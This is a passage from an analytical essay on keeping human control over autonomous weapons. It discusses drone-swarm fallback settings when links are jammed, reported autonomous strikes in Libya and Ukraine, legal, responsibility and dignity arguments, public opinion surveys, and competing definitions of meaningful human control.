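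Operators learn to spot familiar tests. Hawley found that Patriot crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 when a test departed from its script. His 2007 report quotes the Defense Science Board's panel, which wanted training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Reviewing sixty planted cases at one minute each would take an hour, so most planted cases belong in training.

The benefit of adding a second reviewer is easy to overrate because it depends on the two judging independently. Suppose one reviewer misses 20 per cent of bad targets. Adding an equally good and fully independent reviewer would reduce the share that both miss to 4 per cent, but adding one who always agrees with the first would leave it at 20 per cent. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, but investigators weren't sure they had concluded this independently.

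Cox recounts that the captain of a nearby American ship, USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner but said nothing, because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its superior radar, had better information. Reviewers would be more useful if they recorded separate judgements before talking to each other and if either could stop the strike. This would also help with the problem of authority, since a junior operator could refuse without having to persuade anyone.

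### The comparison with unaided people

Supporters of automation can reply that this holds software to the wrong standard, since people also make terrible mistakes without it. The Vincennes case and Patriot's record against its intended targets both support them. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did damage. Hawley himself accepts highly automated defence against large salvos, where operators who insisted on deciding everything could be overwhelmed.

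Evidence of automation bias doesn't show that people would do better alone. A fair test would give the same mix of targets to people working alone, to the software alone, and to people using the software. If the people using the software did no better than the software alone, their approval would be worth little as a check. If they did worse than the people working alone, the army would have a reason to withdraw the software, or at least to change how it presents its advice.

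Error rates are not enough for this comparison, because targeting software can also increase the number of attacks. If analysts working alone proposed 50 targets and were wrong about 10 per cent of them, they would cause five wrongful strikes. If software halved the error rate but helped them propose 1,000 targets, they would cause 50 wrongful strikes. An army might still consider the attacks justified by what they achieved, but it could not defend them by citing the lower error rate alone.

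## Lost communications, recall and shutdown

Even a careful reviewer controls a strike only if the decision reaches the drone in time. Suppose one of the twenty drones is diving at a truck at 25 metres a second when the school bus appears. If the picture takes half a second to arrive, the operator takes two seconds to react and the abort command takes another half second to get back, the drone will have flown 75 metres. Over the once-a-minute link that *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes, the command could be delayed by a minute, long enough for the drone to fly 1.5 kilometres.

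An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise that drowns out the signal at the receiver. A jammer near the target may therefore stop the drones from receiving commands while their video still reaches the tablet, so the operator can watch a strike but not stop it. Someone might also imitate the operator's commands, or send false satellite-navigation signals that make a drone miscalculate its position. Authentication helps a drone reject fake commands, but it doesn't help a genuine abort command get through jamming.

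The drones would receive nothing if they flew behind a hill, the enemy jammed them, the tablet's battery ran out or someone shot the operator, and the loss of signal alone wouldn't show which of these had happened. Their designers or commanders have to decide in advance what the drones will do in all of these cases.

### What a weapon can do when contact ends

| Setting | Cost to the military user | Risk to civilians |
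|---|---|---|
| Return | A jammer can end the attack, and the drones may lead the enemy to the launch site | Armed drones fly back over whatever lies below |
| Wait for the link | The drones use up battery and are exposed to enemy fire | A drone may come down wherever its battery runs out |
| Land | The enemy may recover the drone | Live explosives lie where anyone can find them |
| Disable itself | The user loses the drone for good | Falling debris, or live explosives if the mechanism fails |
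| Finish a strike a person has approved | Nobody can call it off if friendly troops move in | Nobody can call it off if a bus arrives |
| Keep searching and striking | The same danger to friendly troops, for longer | Software alone chooses who or what to attack |

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons distinguishes between the last two settings. The 2012 text barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from responding to lost communications by engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 update left the core of the directive unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

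The rule doesn't cover weapons that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous. If one of these loses its link, it may continue an engagement until its time limit runs out. It must then stop, because it can't get input from the operator.

### Why jamming has encouraged autonomy

In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Both sides also now routinely use "last-mile" autonomy, in which a pilot finds and marks a target and software steers the drone through the final seconds, even if the radio link is lost.

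Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, though the starting number may have been small. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A person still picks the target, but a drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the strike during that time.

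Automating more than the last 500 metres also has advantages. A drone that flies without a control link gives the enemy no signal to jam and doesn't reveal its operator's location. If it can also find its own target, it doesn't need a pilot to bring it within sight of one.

An operator's ability to veto any strike depends on the same link. If the drones need approval to strike, jamming stops the attack, but if they strike unless the operator objects, jamming blocks the objection and the attack goes ahead. An army could instead let the drones strike only if they have received a confirmation signal recently, for example in the past ten seconds. Losing the link would then stop them, so an enemy could stop them with an effective jammer, which is the weakness the army wanted autonomy to avoid.

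Michael Carey, who heads an American AI association, draws a more radical conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He calls the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead", because it depends on a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. He grants that approval still works with fibre-optic drones and where there is little jamming, but thinks it can't be the main safeguard if it fails under the usual conditions of a modern war. This is a good argument against relying on approval alone, but a less convincing one for striking without approval, since an army could instead accept that some attacks must be abandoned when the link is lost.

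### Limits that work without a link

Carey would have commanders make their decisions earlier. They would divide the map into cells, classify each by the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and set the most autonomy that any drone may use there during a fixed period. Better-tested systems could have more autonomy. The drones would store the map and switch to their most restrictive mode when the period ended. If a strike went wrong, investigators could ask who had classified the cell as low-risk and what that person knew.

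These limits need no radio, but each depends on equipment aboard the drone. A limit on duration is the most dependable, since it needs only a clock. A limit on area needs navigation. Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows as it flies. It can also compare camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, as Russia's V2U drone does, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Carey would not allow a drone to act autonomously in a cell if its possible position error was too large for that cell. If the error could reach 200 metres, for example, a commander would need to draw the boundary at least 200 metres short of the nearest village.

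A limit on target type depends on the recognition software, and it doesn't protect people near a permitted target. A limit on the number of engagements doesn't prevent mistakes, but it restricts how many the drones can make. Automatic deactivation ends the danger from a stray drone in the air, but if the mechanism fails, the explosive may remain dangerous on the ground.

Carey concedes that keeping the map accurate as the battle moves is "the real work", and a drone that has lost contact can't receive a correction. The permitted period therefore needs to be short wherever people might arrive on foot or by road.

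### Losing contact after fifteen minutes

Suppose the operator in the running example loses contact with all twenty drones after 15 minutes, before any strike. The mission limits the drones to the search area, one hour, vehicle targets and five strikes. In the remaining 45 minutes, they will find about 90 more objects that their software classes as targets. If the software is wrong about one in ten of these, the results depend heavily on the setting.

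| Setting when contact ends | Most strikes without review | Expected strikes on wrongly identified targets |
|---|---|---|
| Return, land or disable at once | 0 | 0 |
| Continue for five minutes with no cap on strikes | 10 | 1 |
| Continue to the end of the hour with a cap of five | 5 | 0.5 |
| Continue to the end of the hour with no cap | 90 | 9 |

The last column leaves out strikes on real military trucks that cause excessive civilian harm, so it understates the danger.

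The cap seems to work well, but only while the drones can contact one another to share a count. If jamming cuts those links too, each drone can count only its own strikes. Each will find four or five targets in 45 minutes, so a cap of five that every drone applies separately would prevent none of the 90 strikes. The commander could avoid this by allotting one strike each to five drones before launch and letting the other fifteen only search, but one of those fifteen might be the drone that finds the rocket launcher.

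A cap also does not keep the operator's knowledge of the area current. By the last minute of the hour, that knowledge would be 44 minutes old. For a search near a public road, it would be safer for the drones to hold fire, wait a couple of minutes for the link and then return. A commander would have a better case for letting them continue over an empty stretch of front line.

An operator may lose contact with only some of the drones in a group. If the operator recalls twenty drones and only sixteen acknowledge the order, the other four may be on their way back, on the ground or still attacking. The operator has to treat them as armed and active until their time limit has passed. Without a time limit, it would be hard to know when the area was safe to enter.

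### Losing the tablet or its holder

Control through a single tablet can fail even when the radio works, for example if the operator dies. Drones that need approval would then stop striking, but drones that strike unless the operator objects would carry on. The army could require the operator to confirm every few minutes that they are still in control, but this would add to their workload and sometimes halt an attack just because they were busy.

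A second tablet would let someone else take over. The army would have to name that person beforehand and keep them informed about pending strikes, or they would be approving targets without knowing what the first operator had ruled out. A spare tablet is also one more device the enemy could capture.

A captured tablet is worse than a lost one because the enemy may be able to use it to approve strikes. The directive requires designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", with protection proportionate to the possible consequences. Someone other than the holder therefore needs to be able to cancel a tablet's authority. Drones that are out of contact won't receive the cancellation, so it would be safer for the authority to expire unless someone renews it.

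Impersonation also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If a stranger uses an unlocked tablet, the log will list the assigned user as having approved the strike. An assigned user who did approve an unlawful strike could also blame an intruder. Investigators would need a record, stored off the tablet, of how the system checked the user's identity.

The command to stop an attack can have fewer safeguards than the command to start one. An army might require two people to start an attack but let either of them stop it. The army would still have to authenticate the stop command, because an enemy who could imitate it could stop any strike.

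### Reported attacks without human control

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2020 the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) states that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone. The report describes these systems as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

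This wording is weaker than many readers assumed. The "or" makes it unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. The second phrase describes a capability, and the Kargu-2 also has a manual mode, as KPBS (2021) noted. The passage gives no place, date or victim for any autonomous strike. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) puts the likely use in March 2020, but the panel's table of arms transfers lists 27 May as the date the panel identified the Kargu-2.

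The panel based its account of the fighting on sources that included confidential military contacts, UN mission reports, published analyses and social media. A press article in the ICRC's casebook states that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" because of the drones, but in the panel's text those words seem to refer to anti-aircraft missile systems. The manufacturer later denied that its drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The panel's report is reasonable evidence that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, but weak evidence that one attacked anyone without human control.

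The evidence is much stronger for a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the original *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators sent a small drone towards a particular petrol station. Near the station, the drone's software selected a target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall instead and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people.

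Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in debris from this and other attacks, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, so they could see its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object to attack. Kateryna Bondar, of the Washington think tank CSIS, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

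Officials of a country at war supplied most of this evidence, although *Times* reporters saw debris from two such drones. Nvidia identified the computer from photographs, but that doesn't establish what the software did. The missing antennas mean that nobody was steering by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need them either. The target-recognition code distinguishes an autonomous drone from one flying to fixed coordinates, and the public account of that code comes from the Ukrainian side. The drone was probably autonomous, though nobody can be sure which object it was aiming at when it hit the wall.

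People had still chosen the petrol station, normally a civilian site. A working abort command would have helped only if someone had been watching and wanted to spare the people there. Whoever chose the site may therefore bear much of the responsibility, even if software selected the tank.

A third claim concerns Ukraine's own forces. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told *New Scientist* that ten of its quadcopters killed Russian soldiers without human direction in a 2024 trial, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports him saying that the drones had no video or other connection after launch. Evidence of the deaths would therefore have to come from another source, such as a second drone. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the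 story.

Wreckage can also mislead. After a drone crashed in central Kyiv, some experts took its markings as a sign of an AI-controlled swarm. But an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister thought Russia had dropped the debris from another drone as disinformation, according to Interia's Polish report *Tajemniczy incydent w centrum Kijowa. Czy Rosja ma roje dronów AI?*.

The same problem would also arise in enforcing a treaty. As the Hindustan Times points out, a drone that only finishes a pilot's attack and one that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. Enforcing a ban on only the second kind would require evidence about the software, which investigators might get only after a strike. If the module from Zaporizhzhia had been encrypted, they might have had little evidence beyond a consumer computer and the missing antennas.

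## The arguments for requiring human control

People who want to require human control over lethal weapons mainly argue that the law of war requires human judgement, that somebody must be answerable for every killing, and that letting a machine choose whom to kill degrades the person killed. They have to explain why human control is necessary even though a drone that has lost contact with its operator may still hit a lawful target and harm no civilians.

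### The legal argument

The argument from international humanitarian law has three premises:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on its context, such as who is near the truck and what destroying it would achieve.
2. The law makes people responsible for judging this. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
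3. A machine can't judge the context well enough, and it can't owe a legal duty.

The argument's supporters conclude that a person must make these judgements. The third premise combines two claims. The first is about how well software judges, which is a question of fact, and the answer may change as software improves. The second is that software can't owe a legal duty. That doesn't depend on how good the software is, but by itself it doesn't show when a person has to judge, because a commander who sends twenty drones to search an area for an hour has also decided on an attack.

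The roboticist Ronald Arkin disputes the claim about quality, arguing that machines could one day obey the law better than soldiers because machines feel no fear or anger and don't need to protect themselves. A frightened soldier may shoot a man who reaches into his coat, while a robot could wait to see what he takes out. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller has also defended the potential of autonomous weapons, most recently in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to three critics.

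Arkin is right that fear causes unlawful killings, but the operator of the twenty drones isn't in danger from the man with the coat either. Any uncrewed weapon can hold fire without endangering an operator, whether or not a person decides when it fires. Remote operators still get angry and tired, and the Patriot and Vincennes cases show how badly people can judge under pressure. Software might be better than people at recognising tanks and worse at recognising surrender, so an army would have to test it on both.

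Another objection is that the law already deals with the problem. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, responds to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. He thinks most autonomous weapons would be like rifles, which are lawful but can be used unlawfully, rather than biological weapons, which are always unlawful. In his view, an operator who launches an autonomous weapon where it is likely to cause excessive civilian harm has broken the law. Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality*, likewise thinks the crucial question is how to regulate the use of these weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

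Schmitt also explains how a machine might apply the rule of proportionality. Armed forces already have a procedure for estimating civilian harm, based on factors such as a weapon's precision, its blast and the buildings near the target. Schmitt thinks a machine could do this about as reliably as they do. He concedes that it probably couldn't assess military advantage well in the near future, so he suggests that a person set a limit on civilian harm for each kind of target beforehand. The limit would have to be very conservative. Software could then adjust it by rule, for example by raising it for a tank that is part of a large group.

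Suppose a rocket launcher is firing on friendly troops, and a commander decides that destroying it would justify expected harm to up to two civilians. Forty minutes later the troops have withdrawn, so destroying the launcher would achieve much less, but a drone that has lost contact still applies the limit of two. Schmitt says operators would have to be able to adjust such limits as the military situation changes. His solution therefore requires either someone who knows the current situation and can communicate with the drones, or a mission short enough for the limits to stay valid.

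Existing law may well be sufficient in this sense, but only because it already requires a lot of the people who launch a weapon. A duty to approve every strike is harder to derive from that law. Schmitt's reassurance that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage is also out of date if the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is correct.

### The responsibility argument

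The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the principle that someone must be able to answer for each death in a just war. He considers this the least respect we owe an enemy, and thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers whom we could blame:

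- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. They also can't predict or control what it does once it has learned from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commander** accepted a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that a shell may land off target. But the aircraft chooses its own targets, and Sparrow thinks that the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
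- **The machine** can't suffer, so nobody can punish it, and Sparrow thinks we can't hold something responsible if we can't punish it.

He concludes that it would be unethical to use such a weapon.

The argument depends on a very demanding idea of autonomy. Sparrow's aircraft acts on something like its own beliefs and values, and can revise them. He accepts that the comparison with artillery may be close enough for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and he put the autonomous weapons of 2007 in that category. A drone that strikes whatever its software labels "military truck" is autonomous under the Geneva definition, but it is much more like an artillery shell than like Sparrow's aircraft.

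*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One objection to Sparrow is that if the machine makes genuine decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the people who built and used it are responsible. Sparrow would reply that child soldiers make genuine decisions but are too young to blame, while their commanders don't fully control them. But we do blame adults who send children to fight, and using children under 15 in combat is a war crime, whatever the children then do. We could similarly blame a commander for releasing a machine whose behavior nobody could predict.

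#### Whether activation is enough

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander keeps control because they could have chosen not to activate the weapon. The weapon would not have acted without that choice, but it also would not have acted without the officer who bought it or the mechanic who charged its battery. Blame depends on what people knew, or should have found out, about the harm they might cause. If the army told an operator that the drones had passed their tests, and the operator launched them within the rules, the operator may have done nothing wrong.

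In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would give officials a reason to be careful and give relatives of those killed someone to hold responsible. But agreeing to take the blame for something doesn't make a person guilty of it, and the relatives might still not learn why the machine attacked.

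Courts have several ways to assign responsibility, but none of them fully answers Sparrow:

- **Command responsibility** runs into Noll's objection that it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, which a drone can't do. A prosecutor could charge the commander over the decision to use the drone, but as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out, the delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did.
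- **Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. A drone that makes one mistake in a hundred, as its maker warned, may not be defective. American law also shields military contractors who followed the government's reasonably precise specifications and warned it of known dangers, under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*.
- **State responsibility** makes a state answer for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states responsible for harm from autonomous weapons even if no individual had criminal intent.

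Manufacturers and states can compensate a victim's family, but compensation does not establish that any person is guilty. Human soldiers also make honest mistakes that kill civilians, and often nobody is guilty. Sparrow allows for such accidents and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. With today's drones, it should usually be possible to find out who tested them, who set their limits and who launched them, provided the army keeps and discloses records.

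#### When one person activates twenty weapons

Suppose tests show that the drones' software picks a wrong target in one of every hundred strikes. An operator who sends one drone to make one strike takes a 1 per cent risk of a wrongful strike. If all twenty drones strike once each and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99^20). After ten such missions, the chance rises to 87 per cent.

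An operator who supervises many drones knows less about each strike than someone who sends a single drone, but has more reason to expect that one of the strikes will be wrong. This makes it harder to blame the operator for choosing a particular victim, though someone can more easily be blamed for accepting the overall risk. That blame may fall on the operator, the commander who ordered ten missions, and the officials who decided that one person could supervise twenty drones.

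In practice, the operator may get most of the blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with people who work with robot swarms, describes a "moral crumple zone" in which the person nearest the system takes blame for the wider system's failures. The danger is greatest when that person's approval is a formality. The paper recommends sharing responsibility among designers, commanders and others in a way that investigators can trace.

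The paper also distinguishes several gaps in responsibility, following the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. Sometimes nobody can be blamed, sometimes nobody can explain what happened, and sometimes nobody can prevent the harm. Naming the operator as responsible closes at most the first gap. If the drones divided the search among themselves, the operator may be unable to explain why one struck a farmer's truck, and may never have had a chance to stop it.

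### The dignity argument

An autonomous weapon could obey the law and have an answerable commander, yet some critics would still object to it. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that a lawful killing requires a person to consider whether it is justified. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack both morality and mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

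1. Killing someone without any regard for the value of their life wrongs them, apart from the harm of death itself.
2. Only someone who can understand what a life is worth can have that regard.
3. A machine can't understand this.
4. When a weapon selects a person to kill, nobody who understands it has decided on that killing.

An obvious objection is that an artillery shell understands nothing either. Defenders reply that the gunner does understand, and that the shell only carries out the gunner's decision. But gunners often fire at map coordinates and know nothing about the individuals there. *Robots and Respect* (2016) makes a similar objection to a later argument by Sparrow, that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. It calls the supposed difference between these weapons and widely accepted ones illusory.

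One answer is to accept that some familiar weapons are also disrespectful. Sparrow had already said that anti-personnel mines are, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. But applying this answer to artillery would condemn much of ordinary warfare.

The other answer is that software that compares people with a description treats them differently than a gunner firing a shell does. The gunner attacks a place for a reason and accepts that people there will die, while the software sorts individuals into those to kill and those to leave alone. This argument has some force for weapons that target people, but less for weapons that target tanks, since a human gunner may also think only of the tank and not of its crew. The dignity argument therefore better supports restricting weapons that target people than restricting all autonomous weapons. The Red Cross's treaty proposal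 also treats weapons that target people more strictly.

The dignity argument faces a harder problem if autonomous weapons turn out to be safer. Suppose human-approved strikes would kill ten civilians in a campaign and autonomous strikes would kill six. An absolute rule based on dignity would then lead to four more deaths, and those four people might have chosen survival over the protection the rule offers. Defenders could reply that we reject some methods, such as torture, even when they might save lives. But torture causes terrible suffering, while a person under attack may not know whether a human or a machine chose them. The wrong would therefore lie in how the attacker made the decision, and it is hard to say how many lives that wrong should outweigh.

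### What kind of control each argument supports

People who agree that human control is needed may want different things from it. The legal argument requires someone who knows the context, the responsibility argument requires someone who can be held responsible, and the dignity argument requires a human decision about each target. Three ways of using the twenty drones show how one of these requirements can be met without another.

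| Arrangement | Does someone know the context? | Is someone answerable? | Does a person decide on each target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each strike after 20 seconds with a close-up image | Barely, since the image leaves out the surroundings | Yes, but perhaps for other people's mistakes | Yes, at least formally |
| A commander who has watched an empty stretch of front line lets the drones strike vehicles there for ten minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
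| A general accepts responsibility in advance for an hour-long search near a village | No | Yes | No |

The commander at the front line meets the requirements of the legal and responsibility arguments without approving any strike, while the operator who sees the close-up images approves every strike but may not know enough to apply the law. Requiring all three kinds of control would take an informed, accountable person with time to consider each target. If each review took one minute, that person could supervise about seven of the drones instead of twenty.

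### Public support in nine countries

Campaigners and governments both claim to speak for the public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults about military AI, with 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). They also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table gives average answers.

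| Country | AI finds supply routes in satellite images | AI suggests attack options during combat | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
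| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but only in the United Kingdom did its average fall below 4, the middle of the scale. Respondents strongly agreed with the general principle, yet mostly gave lukewarm approval to a system that seems to violate it. The wording of the question may explain part of this, since it described a defence system and "enemy units" and did not mention civilians or mistakes. Some respondents may have pictured a gun that shoots down missiles.

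Jungherr and colleagues also found that support for military AI across the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society. People more willing to use military force also supported military AI more. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to overall support, but people who felt it more strongly supported the autonomous system less. These are correlations, so they don't show what would change people's minds.

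Many respondents had no view. In France, 28.5 per cent answered "cannot assess" or its equivalent for all six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons or of wars in which they are used.

Public opinion has some legal relevance because of the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. In cases that treaties do not cover, the clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Human Rights Watch report that Schmitt answered suggested that fully autonomous weapons might violate the clause. The survey only modestly supports this suggestion, because campaigners can cite the last column of the table, while governments can cite the column before it.

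Surveys can help predict political support for a policy, but they cannot show whether software would spare more civilians than a soldier would, or whether a commander deserves blame. A government that required human control over lethal force would probably find the public sympathetic, but it could not assume the same support for restricting AI that analyses satellite images or suggests attacks.

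## What makes human control meaningful

The survey respondents who agreed that machines should never decide on life and death "without human control" did not have to say how much control is enough. Many campaigners, lawyers and diplomats would say it must be "meaningful". They define the word in several ways, and the definitions lead to different verdicts on the same weapons, including some that navies have used for decades.

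### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 doctrine note from his ministry was less firm. It described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and would be "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the rules of war.

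Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, drew attention to the mismatch in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Even a fully autonomous weapon has someone who sets limits on its mission, so a minister could describe almost any weapon as under human control. Article 36 considered such limits "clearly not sufficient" on their own and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It had three main requirements for each attack:

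- The operator and the planners know about the target area, the aims of the mission, why the system suggested a particular object, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and in the longer term.
- A person takes a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit Article 36 with the first use of the phrase "meaningful human control". By May 2014 it was a major theme of the CCW's discussions. In 2015 about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) recount in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*.

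The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control in name only. Article 36 (2015) explained that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not control the machine in any substantive sense. The operator with twenty drones who approves all 120 proposals without reading them is therefore in the loop but has no meaningful control.

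Beyond that, Roff and Moyes think the word mainly signals that states still have to work out what kind of control they want. They suggest four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely action by a person, and the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

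Good technology alone can't make human control meaningful. Even if a drone does exactly what its makers promised, its operator could still lack control because they don't know who lives in the search area.

Roff and Moyes's strictest rule is that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. A general who orders a campaign does not control each attack in it, because the law expects someone at the tactical level to judge every attack. However, nobody has settled how large an attack can be. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, but the law does not fix how far apart they may be or how long the attack may last. If the drones' whole hour counts as one attack, a single order covers all of it. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to prevent anyone from defining an attack this broadly, since a commander knows less about each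 target as the attack grows.

### Informed decisions and levels of supervision

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, both then at CNAS, looked at what campaigners were asking for and also at how people use existing weapons. They arrived at three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
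3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

As an example of meaningful control, Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows comes from sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. Someone can therefore meet the conditions for meaningful control without seeing the target or having long to think.

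The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado also made a conscious decision, but had too little information and training. The conditions help identify such failures, but they include words like "enough" and "effectively", so whoever applies them must still make the hardest judgements.

Some people see meaningful human control as a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing law. Others want it to be a separate legal requirement, so that a weapon without it would be unlawful even if it could obey every other rule. The three conditions don't resolve this disagreement. CNAS (2015) told states that the conditions help explain how people control today's non-autonomous weapons, but took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept of meaningful human control.

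The roboticist Noel Sharkey instead ranked weapons by how a person and a program divide the work. This version includes Amoroso and Tamburrini's small changes to levels 4 and 5.

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it or abort.
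5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 roughly match in, on and out of the loop. The distinction between levels 2 and 3 is less familiar. At level 2 the operator is supposed to compare targets, while at level 3 they can just keep tapping "yes". But an operator who always takes the first target on the list does hardly more than one who approves everything. The levels describe only how the work is divided between person and machine, so they do not measure how well the person does their part.

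### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition that does not depend on where the person sits in the loop. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which Liu and Xu (2025) summarise in *Human-controllable AI*. According to that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons for and against the action, and if that way of deciding is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for controlling a machine:

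- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons.
- Tracing: some person understands the system and is answerable for what it does.

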